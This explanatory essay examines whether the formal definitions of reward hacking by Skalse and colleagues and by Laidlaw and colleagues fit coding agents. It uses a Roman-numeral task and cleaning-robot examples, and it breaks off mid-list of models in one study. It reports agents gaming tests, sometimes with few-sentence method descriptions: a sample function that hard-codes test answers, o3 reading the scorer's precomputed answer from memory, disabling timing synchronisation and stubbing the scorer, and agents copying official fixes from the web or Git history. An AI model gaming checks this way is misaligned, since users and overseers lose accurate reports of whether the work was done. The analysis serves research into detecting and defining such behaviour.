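# Do formal proxy and true reward definitions capture reward hacking in practice?

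## What is reward hacking, and what does it look like in a coding agent?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score without doing what the people who set the score wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, gives the example of a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. The robot can earn a high reward by pushing things under the table.

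Researchers and AI companies now also use the term "reward hacking" for coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and write programs. In this usage, a coding agent reward hacks when it gets its code to pass the tests without solving the problem.

The formal theory predates most of these cases. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave what they describe as the first formal definition. It requires a proxy reward, which training increases, and a true reward, which falls as a result. A coding agent's test suite usually serves as something like a proxy. The true reward is harder to identify, and it is far from obvious that the definition fits coding agents.

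### A small coding task

Suppose a user asks an agent for a Python function, `roman_to_int`, that converts any Roman numeral from I (1) to MMMCMXCIX (3,999) into an integer. The agent can see and run ten tests. Each test calls the function on one numeral and compares the output with the right answer. The ten numerals are III, VIII, XII, LXVI, CCXX, MDCL, IV, IX, XL and MCMXCIV. The agent's score is the share of these tests that its submitted function passes.

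Reinforcement learning treats a task like this as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, which here consists of the user's instructions, the current text of the files and the output of the last command. The agent then takes an action, which can be editing a file, running the tests or submitting. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. For example, running the tests leads to a state that includes a list of passes and failures. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The reward is 0 for each edit or test run, and submission earns the share of tests passed.

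The "Markov" assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is stronger than it looks, because two agents that reach the same state by different routes and then take the same action must receive the same reward. The reward can depend on the route only if the state records it.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trained language model is one, since it may well write different code when it meets the same files twice. One run from the user's request to submission is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

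G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, and with every reward before submission equal to 0, the return in the Roman-numeral task is simply the final score. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over all the episodes that the policy might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. A policy that submits a perfect function half the time, and a function that passes six tests the other half, has an expected return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

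Ranking policies by expected return gives a policy ordering. Training tends to move up this ordering but may not reach the top. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any process that produces a sequence of policies and tends towards higher reward, because a learning algorithm can't be relied on to find the best policy.

The agent might submit a general solution that reads the numeral from left to right. It adds each letter's value, or subtracts it if the next letter's value is larger, so IX comes out as 9. This solution passes all ten tests and converts every other numeral correctly too.

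An honest but incorrect solution might add the values of the letters and never subtract. It passes the six tests in which no letter comes before one of higher value and fails the other four. For example, it returns 6 for IV and 2,216 for MCMXCIV. The code is a real attempt at the conversion, and the failing tests show where it goes wrong.

The remaining submission comes from an agent that has tried a few general versions, seen some tests fail each time, and then written this:

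```python
def roman_to_int(s):
    answers = {"III": 3, "VIII": 8, "XII": 12, "LXVI": 66,
               "CCXX": 220, "MDCL": 1650, "IV": 4, "IX": 9,
               "XL": 40, "MCMXCIV": 1994}
    return answers.get(s, 0)
```

This is special-casing, because the function stores the expected answers for the ten inputs the agent could see and returns 0 for the other 3,989 numerals.

| Submission | Tests passed | Score | Output for VII | Output for XIV |
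|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 7 | 14 |
| Honest failure | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 7 | 16 |
| Special-cased | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The general solution and the special-cased one get the same score. The special-cased function also scores higher than the honest failure, although the honest failure at least converts VII correctly. Most users who wanted a converter would prefer the honest failure. The numerical size of the user's loss depends on how we define the true reward.

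### Two functions, one going up and one going down

In the informal picture of reward hacking, the proxy reward is the score someone computes, and the true reward is a function assumed to score what the designer or user wanted. Both tend to rise early in training, because a better policy scores higher on both. At some point the true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues draw the curves this way and cite earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed quite suddenly. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

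OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it circled, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20 per cent above human players without needing to finish the course.

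This picture caught on for understandable reasons. It places the fault in the score rather than the learner. DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners case this way, saying that the reward for hitting targets changed which policy was optimal, so a better learning algorithm would not have fixed the problem. The picture also makes the problem measurable, because anyone who has both functions can plot one against the other. It applies to cases without AI, too. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and raise their ratings.

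Skalse and colleagues then ask whether any change of policy could raise expected return on the proxy and lower it on the true reward. Their exact definition strongly affects what counts as a hack, but even the informal version assumes that a true reward exists. This assumption is harmless in the boat race, where the proxy is points, the true reward is something like finishing quickly and ahead of the others, and both are easy to compute.

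### Coding agents outside the textbook

Real coding agents have done cruder things than fill in a table of answers. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, documents several cases from OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, and the scoring code compared the kernel's output with a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the running program's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the timing relied on, so the kernel appeared to take almost no time. In another case, o3 replaced the scorer with a stub that reported success for any program.

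Some authors use a separate term, reward tampering, for interference with the process that produces the score. Replacing the scorer would count as tampering, but special-casing the Roman-numeral function would not, because it doesn't change the tests. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the boundary somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects show up in the state.

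How often reward hacking happens depends heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its task collections, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the entire scoring function, though it says harder tasks or different supporting software may explain some of the gap. Visibility also matters in the Roman-numeral task, because an agent cannot list the expected answers unless it has some way to learn them.

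METR cautions that o3 received no reward for its scores on these evaluations, so "reward hacking" in this case means cheating that the model presumably learned during earlier training.

Developers still track the behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model released in September, covers cheating in both training and later tests. Anthropic found that during reinforcement learning, the model cheated successfully at or near the lowest rate among its recent models. When answers had leaked into its coding environment, the model used them without telling the user roughly as often as earlier models did, but significantly less often than Claude Opus 5. Using a leaked answer resembles special-casing, because in both cases the output comes from the answer key.

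According to the website All Things How, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks with no honest solution. The rate was 12.5 per cent when its standing instructions warned against hacking. These figures are second-hand, and they are weak evidence of how often the model cheats in ordinary work, where tasks can usually be solved honestly.

No one computed a true reward to reach any of these findings. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes reward hacking as "exploiting loopholes that go against the spirit of a task". A person or another model can apply that standard by reading what an agent did, but it is not a function from states and actions to numbers.

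### What it means to have no true reward

The objection that a coding agent has no true reward may mean that nobody wrote the function down, that no function of the kind the theory requires could express what the user wants, or that the user's intention leaves the case open, so there is nothing definite for a function to express. These objections need separate tests. Measurements on coding tasks can address the first but not the second, which concerns what a Markov reward can express. Neither these measurements nor evidence about what a Markov reward can express will resolve the third, because the user's intention doesn't cover the case.

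The mildest of these problems is that the true reward has not been written down. For the Roman-numeral task, one could write it in a few lines as the share of all 3,999 numerals that the submission converts correctly. Nobody has written such a function for a request like "fix this bug and keep the code easy to maintain". OpenAI explained in 2016 that designers often cannot fully specify the behaviour they want, so they use rough proxies that are easy to measure. But a standard can be clear without being written as a function. When METR showed o3 the plan for its fake kernel and asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. If a true reward exists but has not been written down, one can try to estimate it, for example with tests that the agent never sees.

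A deeper objection is that Markov rewards cannot express some preferences a user might have. Suppose a file with the ten expected answers is in the project folder, and the user does not mind if the agent opens it but wants a note saying so. The user wants no such note from an agent that never opened the file. If the state contains only the current files and the output of the last command, then ten steps later it may not show whether the agent opened the file, and a Markov reward has to treat the note the same way in both cases. Skalse and colleagues cite a general result by Abel and colleagues (2021) that Markov rewards cannot specify every ordering over policies, or over whole courses of action. They also cite a result that seems to conflict with this, by Leike and colleagues (2018), that for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal. The two results are compatible because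 a reward can make a chosen policy optimal without ranking all the others correctly. A definition of hacking that compares any two policies, including two mediocre ones, depends on the whole ranking.

In some cases, even the intention behind a task doesn't settle whether an agent cheated. On a task about programming-contest problems, METR saw agents write code to read answers that they mistakenly believed were available. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but conceded that it is not clear that trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating. Another METR task allowed only a small set of operations. Models often used forbidden ones, and METR could not tell whether this was a learned strategy or forgetfulness. In that task the instruction was explicit but the cause of the violation was unclear, so a better understanding of the model might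 resolve the question.

Studying the model would not settle whether the agent cheated in the following variant of the Roman-numeral task. The agent again submits a table, but this one contains all 3,999 numerals with their correct values. The function passes the ten tests and any others the user could add within that range. Some programmers would call it a cheat and others a perfectly good converter. The user asked for a function that works and may never have formed a view on how it should work inside.

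## What do the formal definitions require?

The formal theory sidesteps these problems by taking the true reward as given. Skalse and colleagues start with a Markov decision process but leave out its reward function. They add two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and a set of policies, Π. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under each of them. The two reward functions are a hackable pair relative to Π if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

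J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises expected return on one reward function and lowers it on the other. If Π contains no such policies, the two reward functions are unhackable. When R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is the true reward, unhackability guarantees that no gain on the proxy comes with a loss on the true reward.

### A robot with three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. A reward function is a list of three numbers, one for each room, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans. Suppose the owner values all the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. However, the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and bedroom, [1, 1, 0], or only for the attic,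 [1, 0, 0].

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], no switch between two rows of the table raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The closest case is a switch from the kitchen to the attic, which raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but leaves the true reward at 1.

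Rounding the rooms' values can also be safe or unsafe. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable. The attic and bedroom together still score higher than the kitchen on the proxy, by 2 to 1, but they now score lower on the true reward, by 2.5 to 3. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a proxy can safely leave out details that together matter less than any single detail it keeps. They could not turn this into a simple rule, and their only sure method for the robot is to check that the two reward functions never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

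### What hackability leaves out

Hackability is a property of two reward functions relative to a set of policies, not an event in a single run. A robot trained on the attic-only proxy might happen to clean all three rooms, which earns the maximum on both reward functions, and the pair would still be hackable. Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". So when METR reports that o3 reward hacked in a particular run, it is using the term for something this definition doesn't cover.

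Whether a proxy is hackable can depend on the policy set. Suppose the robot must finish the attic before starting the bedroom, and the bedroom before starting the kitchen. Only four policies remain. Their true returns are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their returns under the attic-only proxy are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The proxy is now unhackable, although neither reward function has changed.

The definition is also symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward makes no difference. This is odd, because people worry about optimising the proxy, not the true reward. Skalse and colleagues considered counting only changes of policy that raise the proxy, but this gives the same definition, because any two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders can be ordered so that the change raises the proxy. But some of these changes would never occur in training. In their example, a policy that solved climate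 change but left the dishes dirty would score lower on a dishwashing agent's proxy than a policy that washed them, and much higher on what people care about overall. This comparison alone makes the proxy and true reward hackable, yet no one expects a dishwashing agent to learn how to solve climate change and then switch to washing dishes.

They worry more about simple policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward. An agent may find these early in training, which could lead its designers to trust the proxy too soon.

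A change that raises the proxy but leaves the true return the same isn't hacking under this definition either. In the Roman-numeral task, whether switching from the honest failure to the special-cased function counts as hacking therefore depends on how the true reward is defined. Suppose it is 1 for a function that converts all 3,999 numerals correctly and 0 for anything else. Both submissions then earn 0, so the switch doesn't count. If the true reward is instead the share of numerals converted correctly, the honest failure earns 2,047/3,999, or about 0.51, because it is right whenever the numeral involves no subtraction. The special-cased function earns 10/3,999, or about 0.0025. The switch now counts, since the proxy rises from 0.6 to 1 while the true return falls. Both are reasonable ways to score a converter, and the user may not have chosen between them.

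### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies are very rare once policies can involve chance. In the robot example, the proxy [1, 1, 0] was unhackable when the robot had to choose a fixed set of rooms, but it becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. A policy that cleans just the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 on each. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable. Cleaning just the attic and cleaning just the kitchen earn the same true reward, so the attic's higher proxy reward was harmless when the choice was fixed. With randomisation, the robot can give up some true reward and still come out ahead on the proxy.

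The general result, Theorem 1, relies on the fact that expected return is linear in visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This works like a shopping bill, with rewards as prices and visit counts as quantities. The prices stay fixed, and a policy can change only the quantities.

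By Theorem 1, if Π contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π must be equivalent on Π. A reward function is trivial if every policy in Π gets the same expected return, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in Π in the same order. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also includes every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. For example, the policies that give every action a positive probability form an open set. The theorem holds for any transition function.

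A short argument applies to non-stationary policies, which can depend on the full history as well as the current state. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is trivial.

1. Some policy is best on both reward functions. To find it, take the policies that tie for best on R₁ and choose the one that does best on R₂. Any policy that beat it on R₂ would have to do worse on R₁, which would make the pair hackable. For the same reason, some policy is worst on both.
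2. Let π_λ be the policy that follows the best policy for the whole episode with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, its expected return rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum on both reward functions.
3. Take any other policy π. Exactly one value of λ matches its return on R₁, and exactly one matches its return on R₂. Suppose these values are 0.3 and 0.7. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then does better than π on R₁ and worse on R₂, so the pair would be hackable.
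4. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy. Both reward functions rank policies by this one number, so their rankings are identical.

This argument doesn't work for stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway in which an agent can go left or right. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking a direction at the start and keeping to it. A stationary policy has no record of that choice, so mixing the action probabilities makes the agent choose again at every step, and it moves back and forth.

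For stationary policies, the proof uses geometry instead. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because expected return is linear in these coordinates, the points with a given return on R₁ lie on a flat surface, as do the points with a given return on R₂. For any policy in the open set, if the two surfaces through its point cross at an angle, some nearby points between them have a higher return on R₁ and a lower return on R₂. Those points belong to policies in Π, since small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. The pair would then be hackable.

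The two surfaces must therefore coincide. Since the surfaces for other levels of return are parallel to these, any two policies in Π that tie on R₁ also tie on R₂, and vice versa. An unhackable pair also can't reverse any strict ranking, so the two reward functions order the policies in Π the same way.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies good enough for a competent learning algorithm to settle on, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best possible return contain an open set. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take some action with at least 99 per cent probability in every state. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from data are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deploying it.

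### Finite policy sets and the limits of the theorem

When Π is finite, however, as it is for deterministic policies in a finite environment, any reward function R₁ has another that is non-trivial, unhackable with respect to it, and not equivalent to it (Theorem 2). The proof gradually changes R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every ranking. A strict ranking between two policies has to pass through a tie before it can reverse, so stopping at the first new tie gives a reward function that ties some policies R₁ ranked differently but doesn't reverse the order of any two.

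The original theorem requires only that Π contain two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit counts of the policies in Π don't all lie on one line. A set of two policies, A and B, shows why the stronger condition is necessary. If R₁ ranks A above B, any other non-trivial reward function either agrees, and is equivalent to R₁, or disagrees, and forms a hackable pair with R₁. The original proof overlooks that any path from R₁ to −R₁ has to pass through a trivial reward function, one that ties A with B.

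Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. It doesn't show that a designer could find such a proxy, or that it would be easier to compute than the true reward.

It isn't clear which of the two theorems better describes a language model. The model's output varies by chance, which suggests that Theorem 1 applies. But the model has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible texts it could be asked to continue, so the policies it can express are a small subset of all policies and probably don't contain the open set that Theorem 1 requires. Skalse and colleagues show with small examples that infinite policy sets without an open set may or may not allow unhackable pairs, and they describe their account of such sets as incomplete. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't strictly prove that a given model's test suite is hackable, but it would be rash to assume that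 the model's policies avoid every conflict between the tests and what the user wants.

They also acknowledge that they consider only finite environments and Markov rewards, which leaves open whether the result extends to history-based rewards. They call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because of symmetry and cases like the dishwashing agent. To relax it, they suggest either ignoring conflicts in which the two policies' true returns differ by less than some small amount, or weighting each conflict by the probability that training would encounter it. The weighting requires assumptions about how training moves through the possible policies.

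This strictness makes the definition hard to use on coding agents. If nearly every test suite is hackable, a developer who finds that a particular one is hackable learns very little about what an agent trained on it will do.

### Comparing the trained policy with a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) think a definition of reward hacking should do two things, one of which is to separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that have nothing to do with the goal. Training an agent on the negative of the true reward will certainly lower the true return, but calling this reward hacking would be strange, because the negative was never a plausible proxy. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, the true reward and its negative are a hackable pair like any other.

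The definition should also set a threshold for how low the true return must fall. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its answers. If training goes on too long and the model produces nonsense, almost everyone would agree that it has hacked the reward, but the case is much less clear if its answers are only mediocre.

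Laidlaw and colleagues find the earlier definition far too restrictive because it counts a proxy as unhackable only if it is the true reward up to a change of scale. This fairly describes Theorem 1 but leaves out the finite policy sets of Theorem 2. They also reject an approach from other work that requires the proxy and the true reward to differ by no more than a fixed amount in every state. They find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states.

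Their own definition relies on a base policy, which is the reference behaviour before optimisation. They argue that designers usually have some ordinary range of behaviour in mind and choose a reward that tracks the goal within it. Definition 4.1 expresses this as a correlation. Write R for the true reward and R̃ for the candidate proxy, and let m and m̃ be their averages over the states and actions that the base policy visits, with σ and σ̃ as their standard deviations. Then R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if

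r = E[ ((R̃(s, a) − m̃) / σ̃) × ((R(s, a) − m) / σ) ] > 0,

where the expectation E is also over the states and actions visited by the base policy. The proxy and the true reward can differ wildly elsewhere.

Under Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true return than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

The proxy itself is hackable if this holds for some policy that is optimal for the proxy. The definition therefore distinguishes a trained policy that hacks from a proxy that is hackable. The threshold makes practical sense because a designer whose trained policy falls below it might have done better to keep the base policy.

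Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate both definitions with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars follow the base policy, a standard model of human driving, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes, so average speed qualifies as a proxy. When trained to maximize average speed, the cars block the on-ramps. Motorway traffic flows freely and average speed rises, but the drivers on the ramps never get to work. Total commuting time is far longer than under the base policy, so this counts as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues report the same pattern in four other settings. They also use the definition of reward hacking to derive a method for preventing it, which keeps the trained policy close to the base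 policy.

Whether a policy counts as reward hacking can depend heavily on the choice of base policy. In the cleaning robot example with the attic-only proxy, if the base policy cleans each room independently with probability ½, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.58, and the base policy's true return is 1.5. A trained robot that cleans only the attic gets a true return of 1, so it is reward hacking. If the base policy instead cleans each room with probability ¼, the correlation is the same, but the base policy's true return drops to 0.75. Cleaning only the attic is then an improvement, and the proxy is no longer hackable.

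This definition is usually the more lenient of the two. With the base policy that cleans each room half the time, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is not hackable, even if the robot can randomise, because every optimal policy for this proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom and earns a true reward of at least 2. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, the same pair is hackable because of the coin-flipping policy, which a well-trained robot would have no reason to adopt.

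The two definitions nearly agree when Π contains only the base policy and the trained policy. If the trained policy does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, the pair of reward functions is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, and the policy's true reward is also below the threshold set by Laidlaw and colleagues. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) restrict the policy set in this way in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method corrects a faulty proxy using people's preferences between the behaviour of the trained policy and a reference policy. They prove that once further corrections stop changing the trained policy, it does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward, which rules out hacking in both senses for those two policies. The proof assumes, among other things, that the preferences contain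 no errors. The result shows that Skalse and colleagues' strict definition is much more usable when Π contains only the policies that matter in practice.

The correlation test has a weakness in coding tasks, where the agent typically receives its whole reward on submission. Suppose submissions make up one in twenty of the base policy's steps, after discounting, and both rewards are 0 at every other step. Let the proxy and the true reward on submission each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and make them independent, so that passing the tests gives no information about code quality. The correlation over all steps is still about 0.49, because both rewards are 0 at the same times, so a useless test suite would easily qualify as a proxy. Treating the whole submission as a single action avoids this, since the correlation falls to 0. Laidlaw and colleagues do something similar for human feedback,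 treating a complete answer as one action.

Anyone who wants to apply either definition to a coding agent has to supply several things that the definition takes as given.

| Taken as given | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | A Markov reward, assumed to exist | A Markov reward, assumed to exist but unknown to the designer |
| Proxy | Any other Markov reward | A Markov reward that correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy |
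| Policy set | Chosen by the user of the definition, and can reverse the verdict | All policies, when finding the best one for the proxy |
| Base policy | None | Chosen by the user of the definition, and can reverse the verdict |
| Threshold | None: any fall in true return counts if the proxy rises | The true return of the base policy |

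## Does the true return fall when an agent special-cases tests?

Special-casing tests raises the proxy, but neither definition counts it as reward hacking unless the true return also falls. Whether the true return falls depends on what the agent would have submitted otherwise and on what the true reward measures.

Suppose an agent works through 100 programming problems like the Roman-numeral task, and each problem is one episode. The proxy reward is 1 if the submission passes every visible test and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the submission gives the right answer for every valid input and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected return under either reward is the share of problems on which it earns that reward. The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured.

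The base policy solves 40 problems. On the other 60, it submits an honest attempt that fails some of the tests, so its proxy return and true return are both 0.40. After further training, the agent solves the same 40 problems and hard-codes the expected answers for the other 60. The proxy return rises to 1.00, but the true return stays at 0.40 because a program that only stores ten expected answers is still incorrect.

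These two policies have the same true return, so moving from one to the other isn't the reversal that Skalse and colleagues require. The true return also stays at or above the base policy's, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues require it to drop below. This is therefore not reward hacking under either definition, even though the agent faked 60 of its 100 solutions.

The pair of reward functions may still be hackable through other policies that the agent could have learned but didn't. A policy that hard-codes 50 problems and fails the other 50 has a proxy return of 0.50 and a true return of 0. Switching to it from the base policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable if the policy set contains both policies. The proxy is also hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because a policy that hard-codes all 100 problems is optimal for the proxy but solves none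 of them.

None of this shows up in the base policy's behaviour. Its submissions pass the tests exactly when they are correct, so the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 1, treating each submission as a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the trained policy's true return that depends on this correlation and on how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy's behaviour. The bound assumes that the trained policy only does things the base policy has some chance of doing. The base policy never hard-codes an answer, so the bound doesn't apply to a trained policy that does.

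### Changing the policy or the true reward

The true return stays flat only because the example treats a fake solution and an honest failure as equally worthless. If honest failures earned partial credit, the true return would fall, as in the Roman-numeral task. Even without partial credit, small changes to the example can change the conclusion.

Suppose the trained agent also hard-codes 10 problems that it used to solve, perhaps because hard-coding takes fewer steps. The proxy return is still 1.00, but the true return falls to 0.30. Most people would see a difference of degree between faking 60 solutions and faking 70, but both definitions count only the second as hacking.

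The true reward might also penalize the agent for misleading the user, for example by subtracting 0.5 for each failed submission it presents as a success. The policy that solves 40 problems and hard-codes 60 then has a true return of 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.10. The base policy admits its failures and stays at 0.40. Without the penalty, hard-coding did not change the true return, but now it lowers it and so counts as hacking.

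Training can also make an agent better at programming while it learns to cheat. Suppose the agent learns to solve 20 more problems and hard-codes the remaining 40. Its true return is 0.60 without the penalty for false claims and 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.40 with it. Neither figure is below the base policy's 0.40, so the change from the base policy doesn't count as hacking in either case.

| Policy | Solved | Hard-coded | Proxy return | True return, correctness only | True return, with a charge of 0.5 |
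|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hard-codes its failures | 40 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.40 (not hacking) | 0.10 (hacking) |
| Also hard-codes 10 it used to solve | 30 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.30 (hacking) | −0.05 (hacking) |
| Solves 20 more, hard-codes the rest | 60 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 (not hacking) | 0.40 (not hacking) |

The last policy is the hardest case for the definitions, because its real improvement offsets 40 fake solutions. A slightly larger penalty would also reverse the verdict. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 would lower the policy's true return to 0.396, just below the base policy's, and the policy would then count as a hack.

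We can separate the cheating from the improvement by comparing this policy with an honest one that solves the same 60 problems and openly fails the other 40. The honest policy's proxy and true returns are both 0.60. Switching from it to the cheating policy raises the proxy return to 1.00 and, with the charge, lowers the true return to 0.40, which is a reversal under the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Without the charge, the true return doesn't fall even in this comparison, because it is 0.60 for both policies. The training run may also never have produced the honest policy, in which case someone has to think of it and add it to the policy set.

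### Correct patches that evaluators call cheating

In the cases so far, cheating produced programs that don't work, but some coding agents cheat and hand in a correct program. This happens on benchmarks in the SWE-bench family, which are built from real bugs that programmers have already fixed. The agent gets the project's files as they stood before the fix and has to repair the bug, and hidden tests check the repair. Projects like these use Git, which keeps every saved version, or commit, of the files. If the benchmark's builders copy a whole project and merely rewind it, the later commits may still be on the disk, including the official fix. An agent with internet access can also look for the fix online.

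NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of cheating on evaluations. In "solution contamination", a model gets information that reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score highly without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Special-casing tests is grader gaming, and copying the official fix is solution contamination.

In the example with 100 problems, suppose the agent solves 40 by itself and copies a correct official fix for each of the other 60. All 100 programs work, so its proxy and true returns are both 1.00, the maximum. If correctness is the true reward, this cannot count as hacking under either definition.

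Researchers who audit coding agents call it cheating anyway, and it appears to be common. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, without being told which runs had passed. In 57 per cent of the runs, the model found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it searched the project's Git history for the commit with the fix and extracted it. Altogether, the model had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of the successful runs.

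Cursor then deleted the history and restricted internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If 63 per cent of the earlier successes used a retrieved fix, then about 55 per cent of all runs succeeded that way, yet the score fell by only 14 points. So if the auditor classified the runs correctly, the model could apparently work out many of the fixes it had copied.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, audited three openly available models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks. With an ordinary prompt and internet access, the models passed the tests with the help of a successful shortcut in 35.7 to 72.1 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The rate was at most 7.7 per cent on a second benchmark, DeepSWE. A panel of three language models judged the runs. Human annotators checked 400 of them and agreed with the panel 82.3 per cent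 of the time about whether a shortcut had succeeded. The exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two benchmarks is far too large to come from judging errors alone.

The same behaviour can appear during training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model their company, Poolside, was training with reinforcement learning rose 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent. Poolside found that the agent was searching the Git history for the reference solution. Leaked history may matter less for other models. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) estimate that it inflates success rates on the public version of SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9 per cent for the models it affects.

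### Searching for a fix that isn't there

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would look for the official fix when there was none to find. The study used 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed later commits from the Git history, blocked the network and made the files read-only, so an agent could inspect the code but not change it. Eight models attempted each task three times:

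- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash
- GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash
- Kimi K2.7 Code and Kimi K3
- MiMo V2.6 Flash
- MiniMax M2.7 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash

Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

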